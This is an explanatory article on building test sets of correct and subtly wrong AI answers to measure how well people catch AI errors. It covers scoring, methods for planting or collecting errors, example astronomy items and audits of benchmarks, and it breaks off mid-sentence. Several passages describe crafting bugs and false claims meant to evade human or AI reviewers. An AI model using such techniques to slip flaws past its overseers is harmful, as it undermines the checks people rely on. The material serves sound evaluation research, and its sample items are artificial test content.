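# Testing how people judge AI outputs with sets of correct and subtly wrong answers

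## What a mixed set of AI outputs measures

A mixed set is a collection of tasks, each paired with an answer from a generative AI system, with some answers correct and others wrong. Only the testers who build the set know which are which, and they record which answers the test takers accept, question or correct. Researchers use mixed sets to find out how well people catch AI mistakes, how readily they follow wrong advice, and whether their trust in a system matches how often it is right.

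An item is a task and the AI output for it. The ground truth is the testers' record of whether each output is correct and, if not, where it goes wrong. The wrong outputs need to be subtle because testers learn little from an error that nearly everybody catches, such as dating the first Moon landing to 1869. A more useful error is in an otherwise true sentence, such as the wrong planet next to a correct date.

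### Ten answers and one reader

Suppose a tester gives a reader ten chatbot answers about astronomy, four of which are wrong, and asks the reader to accept each answer or flag it as wrong. The error share of this set is 40%.

| No. | Chatbot's answer | Ground truth | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System. | Correct | Accepts |
| 2 | Sunlight takes about eight seconds to reach the Earth. | Wrong (eight minutes) | Flags |
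| 3 | The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. | Correct | Flags |
| 4 | Venus has a hotter surface than Mercury. | Correct | Accepts |
| 5 | William Herschel discovered Neptune in 1781. | Wrong (Uranus) | Accepts |
| 6 | The Moon goes round the Earth in about 27 days. | Correct | Accepts |
| 7 | Summers are warm because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. | Wrong (the cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis) | Accepts |
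| 8 | Saturn is less dense than water. | Correct | Accepts |
| 9 | In a solar eclipse the Earth passes between the Sun and the Moon. | Wrong (the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth) | Flags |
| 10 | Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in July 1969. | Correct | Accepts |

Each verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on the ground truth and on what the reader did.

| | Reader flags the output | Reader accepts the output |
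|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong (4 items)** | Hit: 2 (answers 2 and 9) | Miss: 2 (answers 5 and 7) |
| **Output is correct (6 items)** | False alarm: 1 (answer 3) | Correct acceptance: 5 (answers 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10) |

The reader agreed with the ground truth on seven answers out of ten. Six of the ten were correct, so someone who accepted all ten without reading them would have scored six, only one fewer than the reader.

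### Why the set needs both kinds of item

A set needs both correct and wrong answers to reveal whether a person is simply accepting or rejecting everything. If it contained only six correct answers, a person who accepted everything would score six out of six, the same as an expert. If it contained only four wrong answers, a person who rejected everything would also get a perfect score. When all ten answers are included, the person who accepts everything has no hits, meaning they catch none of the wrong answers, and the person who rejects everything has six false alarms, one for each correct answer.

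It makes sense to read the two rows of the table separately. The reader caught two of the four wrong answers and wrongly flagged one of the six correct ones. A tester can use these two rates to estimate how well the reader tells wrong outputs from correct ones (her sensitivity) separately from how much evidence she needs before she flags an output (her criterion).

Testing judges only on wrong answers can hide how often they reject correct ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as judges instead of people. The models audited restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with a correct version and a version containing an error planted by the testers. Pooled over the five judges, the share of wrong versions rejected never fell below 99.3%. But one judge also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and that share rose to 96% as the recommendations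 came with more detailed accounts of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work. The detection was genuine, since the violated requirement was correctly named in 98% of the catches. An experimenter who had shown only the wrong versions would have thought that judge was excellent, even though it would have rejected nearly everything in practice.

The human participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) erred the other way. They answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time, the same share as in the astronomy set. The most helpful support was an explanation from a language model. With it, participants agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones. With the other kinds of support, they scored no higher than the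 60% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

### Detecting an error, acting on advice, trusting the system

Error detection means telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Reliance is a behavior, specifically whether the output affects what a person does next. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect outputs and under-reliance as ignoring correct ones. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct outputs from wrong ones and therefore follows only the correct ones. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will get things right, and testers usually measure it by asking people about it.

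Detecting errors, relying on the right outputs and trusting the AI to the right degree don't always go together. A person can detect an error and still act on the output, because she has no better answer or no authority to change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who oversee AI systems at work need both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. A person can also avoid bad advice without detecting the error, by ignoring the chatbot and answering from her own knowledge. And a person who correctly says that the astronomy chatbot is right six times in ten trusts it to the right degree, but may not know which answers to doubt.

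There is experimental evidence for the gap between trust and detection. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave students 30 hard quiz questions and a simulated chatbot, which answered 21 of them correctly and 9 with a plausible falsehood. Some students got a chatbot with a neutral tone and others a polite one. Students with the polite chatbot chose the false answer on 20% of trials, against 25% for the neutral one, and they were slightly better at telling true answers from false (0.80 against 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The effect is small, and the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Between the two campuses in the study, the opposite happened. Cadets at West Point trusted the chatbot less than students at Clemson University did, but they were not measurably better at telling when it was wrong. (Anyone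 who looks up these results should know that Pak and colleagues label the cells differently: for them a hit is agreement with a correct answer, and a false alarm is agreement with a false one.)

Researchers have studied whether people rely on AI answers much more than whether they doubt or check them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, split the process into scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance. Their table of eighteen studies marks reliance as a focus in all eighteen, verification in six and scepticism in two. When people in such a study follow fewer wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they grew more suspicious, checked more, or followed less advice of any kind.

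### Misconceptions

In the astronomy set, a person who believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest to the Sun will accept answer 7, which is wrong, and flag answer 3, which is correct. This one belief causes both a miss and a false alarm. It is a misconception, meaning a stable false belief that produces a predictable pattern of wrong judgments. The miss on answer 5 may instead come from not remembering which planet Herschel found.

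People can also have misconceptions about the AI itself. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs that it is accurate. Someone who believes this will accept fluent errors in astronomy and tax law alike, and may flag a correct answer because it is clumsily written. Two verdicts are weak evidence of any belief, so a tester who suspects one would want several more items that test for it.

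### How the test differs from a model benchmark

A mixed set measures how well a person judges a model's answers. A benchmark for language models also uses questions with known answers, but it scores the model. In a mixed set, the testers can choose how accurate the AI's answers are.

A tester can judge what share of wrong answers would be realistic from benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining to answer loses no points. In 2026 even the most accurate model on it, Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which means it answered about 24% wrongly and declined about 9%. Everyday requests may well produce fewer errors than these questions.

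Nobody can tell from a benchmark score how many of the wrong answers a user would notice, or even whether the correct ones would help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which lay people working with leading language models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people who used their usual resources.

### Where the method comes from

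Most parts of this method are older than chatbots. The four cells of the table come from inspection and monitoring experiments, in which an operator watches for faults or signals and the experimenter knows when one is present. Chen and colleagues point to decades of such research, which separated an operator's sensitivity from the general readiness to respond. It also showed that a decision aid can change how readily people respond without making them better at telling a signal from its absence.

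Automation researchers then studied what happens when a machine produces its own judgment. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, meaning neglect. At about the same time Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants made errors of omission, missing events that the aid had failed to report, and errors of commission, following the aid when it was wrong. Automation bias is the usual name for this tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own checking.

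Another source is the judge-advisor experiment from the psychology of advice, in which a "judge" makes a decision with help from an "advisor". Researchers have since used an AI as the advisor, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge of these studies to around 2020. The AI typically predicted a single label, such as yes or no, so the judge could accept or reject it and the experimenter could easily score the choice.

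### What generative AI changed

With a chatbot, the judge may have several paragraphs to check instead of one label. Checking them takes effort, and tools meant to save that effort can make judges less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants vetted AI-generated answers with different kinds of help. When a language model explained whether the source supported the answer, participants worked fast, but they relied on the explanation too much and their accuracy suffered. There were signs that long answers made this worse.

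Partial errors are even harder to handle. According to Passi and colleagues, most research on appropriate reliance assumes that an output is either fully right or fully wrong and that somebody knows which. That assumption doesn't hold for a paragraph with nine true claims and one false one, or for a text that misleads by omission. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A tester who uses outputs like these has to decide whether the verdict applies to the whole text or a single claim in it, and whether flagging a wrong output for a mistaken reason counts as a correct answer.

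*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treats error in generated text as something that arises between the text and its interpreter, rather than as a measurable deviation. If that were true of all errors, no tester could write down a ground truth. It seems plausible for errors of emphasis in a summary, but it is hard to see how it applies to the false claim that Herschel discovered Neptune. That is a good reason to build mixed sets from factual claims like this one.

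Chatbots also give different answers to the same question on different days. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the findings by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, several models correctly answered that England last won a major football trophy in 2025 on some days, but wrongly answered 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

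Participants who used a live chatbot might each face a different test, with errors that nobody had recorded in advance. Pak and colleagues therefore simulated their chatbot. They used commercial chatbots to generate the answers beforehand, including the false ones, and then edited them. During the quiz, the program displayed each answer one word at a time, with short random pauses, so that students would think the chatbot was composing it on the spot.

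## Obtaining the wrong outputs

To get wrong outputs, testers can collect natural errors, which are mistakes an AI system made by itself, or plant errors by editing a correct output, prompting a model to write a wrong version, or simulating the whole system. Natural errors are realistic, but testers can't choose which kinds they get. Planting errors lets them choose the kind of error and where it appears, but they risk testing people on mistakes that no AI system would make.

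### Collecting natural errors

The simplest procedure is to ask a model many questions, check the answers and keep the wrong ones. This takes more work as models improve. To find 40 wrong answers, a tester has to check about 160 answers if the model errs on a quarter of the questions, and about 2,000 if it errs on 2%.

Harder questions produce more errors. For *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets of correct and flawed solutions, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose 319 medical exam questions so that an early-2024 version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Testers can also ask a question that has no answer. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues list, an AI-generated persona for product research made up a response to such a question. For code, *BugPilot* (2025) had AI agents add features to existing programs and kept the cases where the new feature unintentionally broke the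 program's tests.

If the wrong answers come from hard questions and the correct ones from easy questions, a person who flags whatever sounds difficult will seem good at spotting errors. One remedy is to ask the model the same question until it has given both a correct and a wrong answer. Testers can also only collect natural errors that somebody has noticed, and this weakness has no similar remedy.

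### Editing a correct output by hand

A tester who changes one thing in a correct output knows exactly what is wrong and where. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for instance, planted errors in scientific manuscripts. It changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the true figure in another, and it changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

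However, testers can only plant mistakes they can think of, and their edits can leave traces. A sentence in the tester's own style may stand out from the chatbot's, or the tester may forget to change another sentence that depended on the one they edited. The contradictions in the manuscripts were deliberate, but in a test of factual knowledge, a leftover contradiction would let people catch the error without knowing the fact.

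Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, combined a natural error with hand editing. They kept asking ChatGPT which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science until it had produced one passage with the correct answer (the United Kingdom) and one with a wrong answer (Germany). They edited each passage into a single paragraph of at most 180 words, with the answer first and parallel supporting details, so that each praised the universities of the country it named. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase each passage and corrected any paraphrase that had drifted from the original, which gave them three correct and three wrong passages.

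The 252 participants each read one, two or three of these passages. When the passages disagreed, participants thought the AI was less capable but answered the comprehension questions somewhat better. This improvement appeared with two passages but not with three, where many participants seem to have gone with the majority. When all the passages agreed, participants almost always followed them. Of the 19 participants who had known the correct answer beforehand and then read only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer. Some of them may only have been reporting the passage's answer, since the final question was part of a reading-comprehension test. These results all come from a single question about Nobel prizes, so they are more useful as a guide to building a matched set than as evidence of how people read chatbots in general.

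### Prompting a model for a wrong version

Prompting a model to insert errors takes much less work than editing them in by hand. *Tricky²* (2026) prompts a model to insert exactly one new bug from a fixed list of kinds, leave comments and formatting alone, and report where it made the change. The researchers say that natural errors would be more realistic, but that collecting enough of them is infeasible.

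Length often reveals these errors. *Chainpoll* (2023) describes a question-answering set for which ChatGPT had written wrong answers on request. The wrong answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. Somebody who knew nothing about the subject could catch about 95% of the errors by flagging every answer of 25 characters or more, and would wrongly flag about 10% of the correct answers. More recent sets can have the same flaw. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses 15,443 pairs of answers about financial documents, in which the wrong answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.

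*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' wrong answers tend to be longer even when nobody asked for a wrong answer. Someone who has learned to distrust long answers is therefore using a real cue, which testers remove if they trim all the answers to the same length. I think testers should trim if they want to know whether people can spot a false claim, and leave the lengths alone if they want to predict how people will do with a particular chatbot.

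Model-written errors can also be too neat. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators trying to tell model-written student programs from real ones mistook 164 of the 196 model-written programs for human work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78). But the model mostly produced clean, textbook-style bugs with a single cause, while the students' errors were messier. A set of planted errors can therefore be unrealistic as a whole even when each error passes for a real one.

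Testers also cannot rely on the model to make its errors subtle. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft deceptive solutions to graduate-level science questions and asked experts to make them good enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts.

### Simulating the whole system

In a simulation, testers control what the AI system appears to do during the whole session. Pak and colleagues simulated a quiz chatbot this way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) built a system for making diagrams and gave it an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, on easier or harder tasks. Their 577 participants used the system less after seeing more errors. The researchers were surprised that errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

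A less complete simulation uses a real chatbot and alters its responses. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's responses while participants worked, then checked their submitted work for it. Participants had a search engine open on the same screen.

Simulations don't allow all the freedom of ordinary use. A scripted chatbot can't handle an unforeseen follow-up question, and a real one may correct the planted claim when the user asks about it again. The pattern of errors may also be odd, for example if the system fails at a trivial task and then does a hard one perfectly. Anthis and colleagues' result suggests that people may not mind this much, at least when making diagrams.

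### OpenAI's inserted bugs and what came after

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant errors on a large scale to train and test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. The contractors edited subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They also ran an AI reviewer on the altered code and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find, both for the researchers and for the AI reviewer.

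The natural bugs used for comparison came from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear problem. People found the inserted bugs harder to catch than these natural ones, and the inserted bugs were also more severe on average. But a person had already caught every bug in the natural set once, so this result doesn't show that natural errors in general are easy to catch.

Another result from the same project suggests how often raters miss natural errors. Contractors used CriticGPT's reviews to re-rate ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless but in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. They lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without such reviews, a second rater marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. A set of natural errors built from the problems first raters reported would contain none of these missed errors.

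Raters agreed more often about which reviews were good when the bug had been planted and they had a note about it. But CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on planted bugs, learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. People who practise on planted errors might pick up the same habit, though the experiment didn't test that.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) got the opposite result on difficulty. It used 42 hardware designs, each with a correct version, a version with a natural bug from a language model, and a version with a mechanically planted bug, such as a swapped operator. Twelve language models reviewed the designs. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud's explanation is that a swapped operator is a single symbol that looks out of place, whereas a model's own bug is part of code generated to look right.

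These two results are compatible. OpenAI's contractors tried to make their errors subtle and could practise against an AI reviewer, while Mahmud's planted bugs came from a mechanical rule. The difficulty of spotting an error depends on how testers planted it or, if it occurred naturally, on who found it first. The hardware reviewers were models, so the gap may be different for people. Still, a tester who uses both planted and natural errors should report the results separately.

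McAleese and colleagues regarded the difference between inserted and natural errors as a key limitation, and proposed training models to insert the bugs. Later projects have mostly prompted models instead, sometimes with experts revising the drafts, or have waited for AI agents to break something by accident, as in *BugPilot*. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses several leading models to insert bugs, and keeps a bug only if the altered program fails its tests. Experienced programmers asked whether a bug was natural or inserted were right 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. This result may not show that the inserted bugs are realistic, because the paper elsewhere describes the "natural" comparison set as a synthetic benchmark too, so the programmers may have been comparing two sorts of planted error.

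### Kinds of error

A set should cover several kinds of error, because a person who is good at spotting wrong dates may be poor at noticing what a text leaves out.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A claim does not match the world | Herschel discovered Neptune. |
| Contradiction | Two parts of the output, or the output and its source, can't both be true | The abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times, the results 2.25 times. |
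| Omission | The output leaves out something the user needs | Instructions for resetting a phone don't mention that this erases the photos. |
| Faulty step, correct result | The conclusion is right but the reasoning isn't | 16/64 equals 1/4 "because the sixes cancel". |
| Invented source | The cited work does not exist, or does not contain the claim | A true claim about sleep comes with a made-up journal article. |
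| Code bug | The program does something other than what the user asked | A loop that should add up ten numbers stops after nine. |

Solutions with faulty steps but correct answers can occur by accident. When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 corrupt worked solutions in mathematics and science, four of the corrupted solutions still had the correct answer.

The wrong answers should resemble the errors current systems make. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), errors of logic and meaning are among the most frequently reported, while models learn syntax more easily. A missing bracket would therefore be an odd error to plant in a program supposedly written by a chatbot.

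Testers also need to spread each type of error across the tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants worked with plans and drafts from GPT-4o to which the researchers had added errors. The types of error differed between tasks, so the researchers could not tell whether the type of error or the task led people to rely too much on the AI.

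### Making "subtly wrong" measurable

The easiest way to measure subtlety is to count the words or lines that differ between the correct version and the wrong one, but a small change can still be obvious. Mahmud's swapped operators were easy to spot, and so is a Moon landing dated to 1869, even though only one digit is wrong.

Pilot catch rates are closer to what testers want to know. To measure one, testers give a few dozen people the wrong output and record what share flag it for the right reason. The result depends on who those people are. In a pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two psychologists read a software specification with three planted problems, without knowing the problems were planted. All three noticed the ethical problem, hidden surveillance of users. Only the programmer flagged the security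 hole, and nobody fully identified the logical contradiction. A pretest this small can show that an error needs expertise, but it can't give a usable rate. If one of three readers catches an error, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 1% to 91%. If 15 of 30 catch it, the interval is 31% to 69%.

Time to verify is a useful third measure. A tester can time how long a knowledgeable checker takes to confirm the error using reference works. Looking up who discovered Neptune takes less than a minute, but the clinicians who checked GPT-4's medical answers for Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. If participants get two minutes per item, an error that takes half an hour to confirm mostly tests whether they already knew the answer.

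A tester could combine the three measures into a rule. For example, a wrong output could count as subtle if it differs from the correct one by at most ten words, between 20% and 80% of pilot readers catch the error, and a checker can confirm it within five minutes. Setting these thresholds before the main test matters more than their exact values.

### Curation step by step

1. Sample tasks from the requests that people actually make, or from an established question bank, and leave out tasks whose answer is in dispute. It helps to ask some people the questions without any AI first. Lee and colleagues chose their question about Nobel laureates partly because only about 20% of pilot participants knew or guessed the answer.

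2. Generate several outputs for each task with a current model. Save the exact prompt, the model's name and version, and the date.

3. Label every output, including those that seem correct. Recchia and colleagues collected 648 explanations that gave the correct verdict on a piece of code, and annotators found problems in 323 of them. If such flaws stay in the "correct" items, a careful participant who flags one gets a false alarm for being right. Doubtful labels need a procedure of their own.

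4. Choose the error kinds and decide how many items of each kind the set needs. Without a list to work from, models that plant errors tend to repeat themselves. The researchers behind *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gave their models a list of defects because the models otherwise settled on one family, usually faulty checks of conditions.

5. Match correct and wrong items on length, tone and difficulty. Whatever editing the wrong outputs get, the correct ones should get too. When GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions for Recchia and colleagues, it also rewrote the correct ones in numbered steps. Testers should also look for leaks at this point. Mahmud removed items in which, for example, a comment in the code marked the correct line.

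6. Pilot the items on people similar to the eventual participants, who must not take the main test themselves.

7. Drop wrong items that everyone catches or no one catches, since they can't separate good judges from poor ones. Before throwing out an item that no one gets right, testers should check its label. In Mahmud's set exactly one module defeated all twelve reviewers, and the cause was a mismatch between the specification and the supposedly correct version.

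Once testers have removed the easiest and hardest errors, the catch rate in the test no longer estimates the catch rate for AI errors in general. Comparisons between participants are less affected. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* dropped 1,838 of its 7,589 items because at least seven of nine models had solved them perfectly. All nine models scored lower on the remaining items, but their ranking by precision (how few unnecessary changes they made) stayed the same. Testers should keep the dropped items and report how many there were.

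### A matched pair and its record

A matched pair consists of a correct and a wrong output for the same task which differ, as far as possible, only in the error. Suppose the task is the question "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and a chatbot gives this correct answer:

> The Moon turns on its axis once in about 27 days, the same time it takes to go round the Earth. That is why we always see the same side. The far side, which a Soviet probe first photographed in 1959, gets as much sunlight as the near side.

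The tester keeps the first two sentences and changes the end of the third to claim that the far side "gets much less sunlight than the near side". Both versions have the same tone and are 49 words long. The tester then fills in a record, shown here with invented pilot results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Chatbot's name and version, prompt, date |
| Original wording | "as much sunlight as" |
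| Altered wording | "much less sunlight than" |
| Kind and place of error | False fact, third sentence |
| Review note | The Moon turns, so the Sun reaches every side of it in the course of a month. |
| Evidence | Title and page of an astronomy textbook |
| Possible misconception | The far side of the Moon is always dark. |
| Pilot, wrong version | 13 of 30 readers flagged it, 11 of them for the right reason |
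| Pilot, correct version | 4 of 30 other readers flagged it |
| Time to verify | 50 seconds |

The review note, which follows the practice of OpenAI's contractors, lets a scorer separate the 11 readers who found the error from the two who flagged the answer for some other reason. The row for the correct version is just as important, because if 12 of the 30 readers had flagged that version too, the tester would suspect that something else in the text, perhaps the mention of the Soviet probe, was putting people off.

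No participant should see both versions of an answer, because comparing them would reveal the error. The usual solution is to make two forms of the test. The first form has the correct answer about the Moon and a wrong answer to another question, and the second form has it the other way round. Half the participants take each form.

### How items age

A set of natural errors shows what one model got wrong at one time. Lee and colleagues' passages came from ChatGPT as it was in September 2023, and the hard medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* were hard for an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Newer models may answer many of these questions correctly and make other mistakes instead. In that case, people who do well on the old items have shown that they can catch errors they are unlikely to see again. The writing style also dates, and participants who recognise it as an old chatbot's may become suspicious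 for that reason alone.

An answer that depends on current facts, such as the latest winner of a tournament, may be correct when the testers write it down and wrong a year later, so its record needs an expiry date.

Planted errors go out of date more slowly than models' own errors, since they don't depend on what a particular model happened to get wrong. But the answer around the error must be believable, and one in clumsy 2023 prose no longer is. Published items may also have been in newer models' training data, which matters if participants may use an AI system to check the answers, because it could recognise the item.

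To refresh a set, testers can run the same tasks through a current model, then label, match and pilot the new outputs as before. The procedure in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* is automatic enough to repeat with each new generation of models, and the researchers have already used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to produce more bugs. If the set uses natural errors, it will probably need many more tasks when refreshed, because the newer model gets more of them right.

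It makes sense to carry some old items into the new set. If people catch 60% of the errors in one year's set and 45% in the next, they may have become less careful, or the errors may have become harder to spot. If they still catch the same share of the errors in the old items, the new errors are probably harder.

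## Establishing which outputs are correct

If testers mislabel an output in a mixed set, people who judge it correctly are marked wrong. Testers have four main ways to decide which outputs are correct, and the best one depends on the task.

| Source of ground truth | Works for | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Questions with one settled answer | The key is old, or several answers are acceptable |
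| Running the code | Programs, calculations, formal proofs | The tests demand too much or too little |
| Source text | Summaries, extracted details, quotations | The source is itself mistaken, or doesn't cover the point |
| Expert adjudication | Diagnoses, legal advice, specialist scholarship | Experts disagree, or share a mistake |

An answer key takes little effort to use, but testers who copy one from an existing question bank also copy its mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traced wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older datasets, and questions with no single defensible answer.

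Running a program shows whether it passes its tests, but a program can pass weak tests and still be wrong. Proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, have a similar limitation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* points out that a proof that passes is reliable only if somebody translated the problem into Lean correctly. The Lean code can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University found this mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but a tester who wanted people to judge the paper couldn't label the paper correct just because the code ran.

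When outputs are based on a source text, testers have to decide whether "correct" means faithful to the source or factually true. If an article claims that Herschel discovered Neptune and a chatbot's summary repeats this, the summary is faithful but false. Participants need to know which meaning to use.

Experts are the slowest and most expensive option, so some projects use AI to choose what experts check first. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, AI models flagged suspicious questions and experts made the corrections. The experts changed 112 questions (3.2% of the total), mostly by clarifying, completing or correcting the reference answer.

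### Partly right, outdated and disputed outputs

When an output is partly right, the simplest solution is to label each claim separately and ask participants to mark the claim they doubt. If participants give one verdict on the whole output, testers need a rule for labeling it, such as counting it as wrong if it contains a false claim that could change what the user does.

It also helps to label factual errors separately from bad writing. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic language tests, used one label for severe flaws and another for lesser ones such as spelling mistakes. The severe label covered both factually wrong answers and very poor machine translations, although only the wrong answers are certain to distort the results. In a mixed set, a clumsy but true answer should stay in the correct group so that testers can see whether people flag it for its style.

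Outdated answers are common in some question banks and almost absent from others. The researchers behind *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) corrected English answer keys before adapting the questions into Korean. They found errors in 13.4% of the keys in Web Questions, a set of factual questions, mainly because the acceptable answers changed over time or the question was too vague. In a set of reasoning problems they found one error in 1,000. (Language models verified these corrections, so the rates are themselves uncertain.)

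The answer to Full Fact's question about England's last major football trophy changed in 2025, and it is 1966 for anyone who thinks the question is about the men's team. A tester could fix the question by specifying "the England women's team" and "as of October 2026", then checking the answer again on the day of the test.

Some questions have no answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests keeping impossible medical calculations in a benchmark and changing the correct answer to "not available". This would also work well in a mixed set, because any figure stated confidently would be a realistic wrong output.

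When reasonable experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence, testers should exclude the item from the main score. They can use it to study how people handle uncertainty, as long as they don't count either verdict as a mistake.

### Why the correct items need as much checking

Testers usually examine the wrong outputs closely, since they have to record what is wrong and where. But they often label an output "correct" merely because it matches the answer key or because nobody has found a fault in it.

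Audits that start from disagreements can miss the same errors. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, the auditors collected every benchmark question on which at least one strong model's answer differed from the key, then looked for faults in the question or key. They note that this can't detect a defect in a question if all the models' answers matched the key. If the key and the AI system's output repeat the same popular myth, nothing prompts anyone to check the question again.

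Suppose a reader flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. Her sensitivity, written d′ and calculated from these two rates, is about 2.5. Now suppose she judges 100 outputs labelled correct, ten of which contain errors that the testers missed. On average she flags 4.5 of the 90 correct outputs and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The testers see a false-alarm rate of 12.5%:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%

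Her d′ now appears to be about 2.0. Almost two-thirds of her supposed false alarms are errors she caught and the testers didn't.

The opposite mistake distorts her scores less. If a tenth of the "wrong" outputs were in fact correct, her hit rate would appear to be 72.5% and her d′ about 2.2. Bad labels matter more in the "correct" group because a careful reader flags few outputs there, so a few extra flags change the false-alarm rate a lot.

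Errors missed in the answers labeled correct also make good and poor judges look more alike. If two readers both have a 5% false alarm rate, d′ would appear to fall from 3.3 to 2.7 for one who catches 95% of errors, but only from 1.4 to 1.1 for one who catches 40%.

These figures hold only if people catch the missed errors as easily as the known ones. Errors that got past the testers are probably harder to spot. If the first reader caught only four of the ten missed errors, her false-alarm rate would appear to be 8.5% and her d′ about 2.2.

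### What the 2026 audits found

Audits of two prominent benchmarks found faults in much more than a tenth of their tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems across all difficulty levels, together 42% of the original 350.

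Earlier checks had suggested a far lower error rate. Epoch AI said that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. So expert review and a random check can miss most of the faults when problems take hours or days to solve.

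Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. This suggests that the old version often penalised models for faults in the problem or the answer key. A mixed set built on it would probably have labelled some correct outputs as wrong, and people who accepted those outputs would have been scored as missing errors.

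In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark in which a model changes an existing program and hidden tests grade the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter went through the 731 public tasks, looking at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways:

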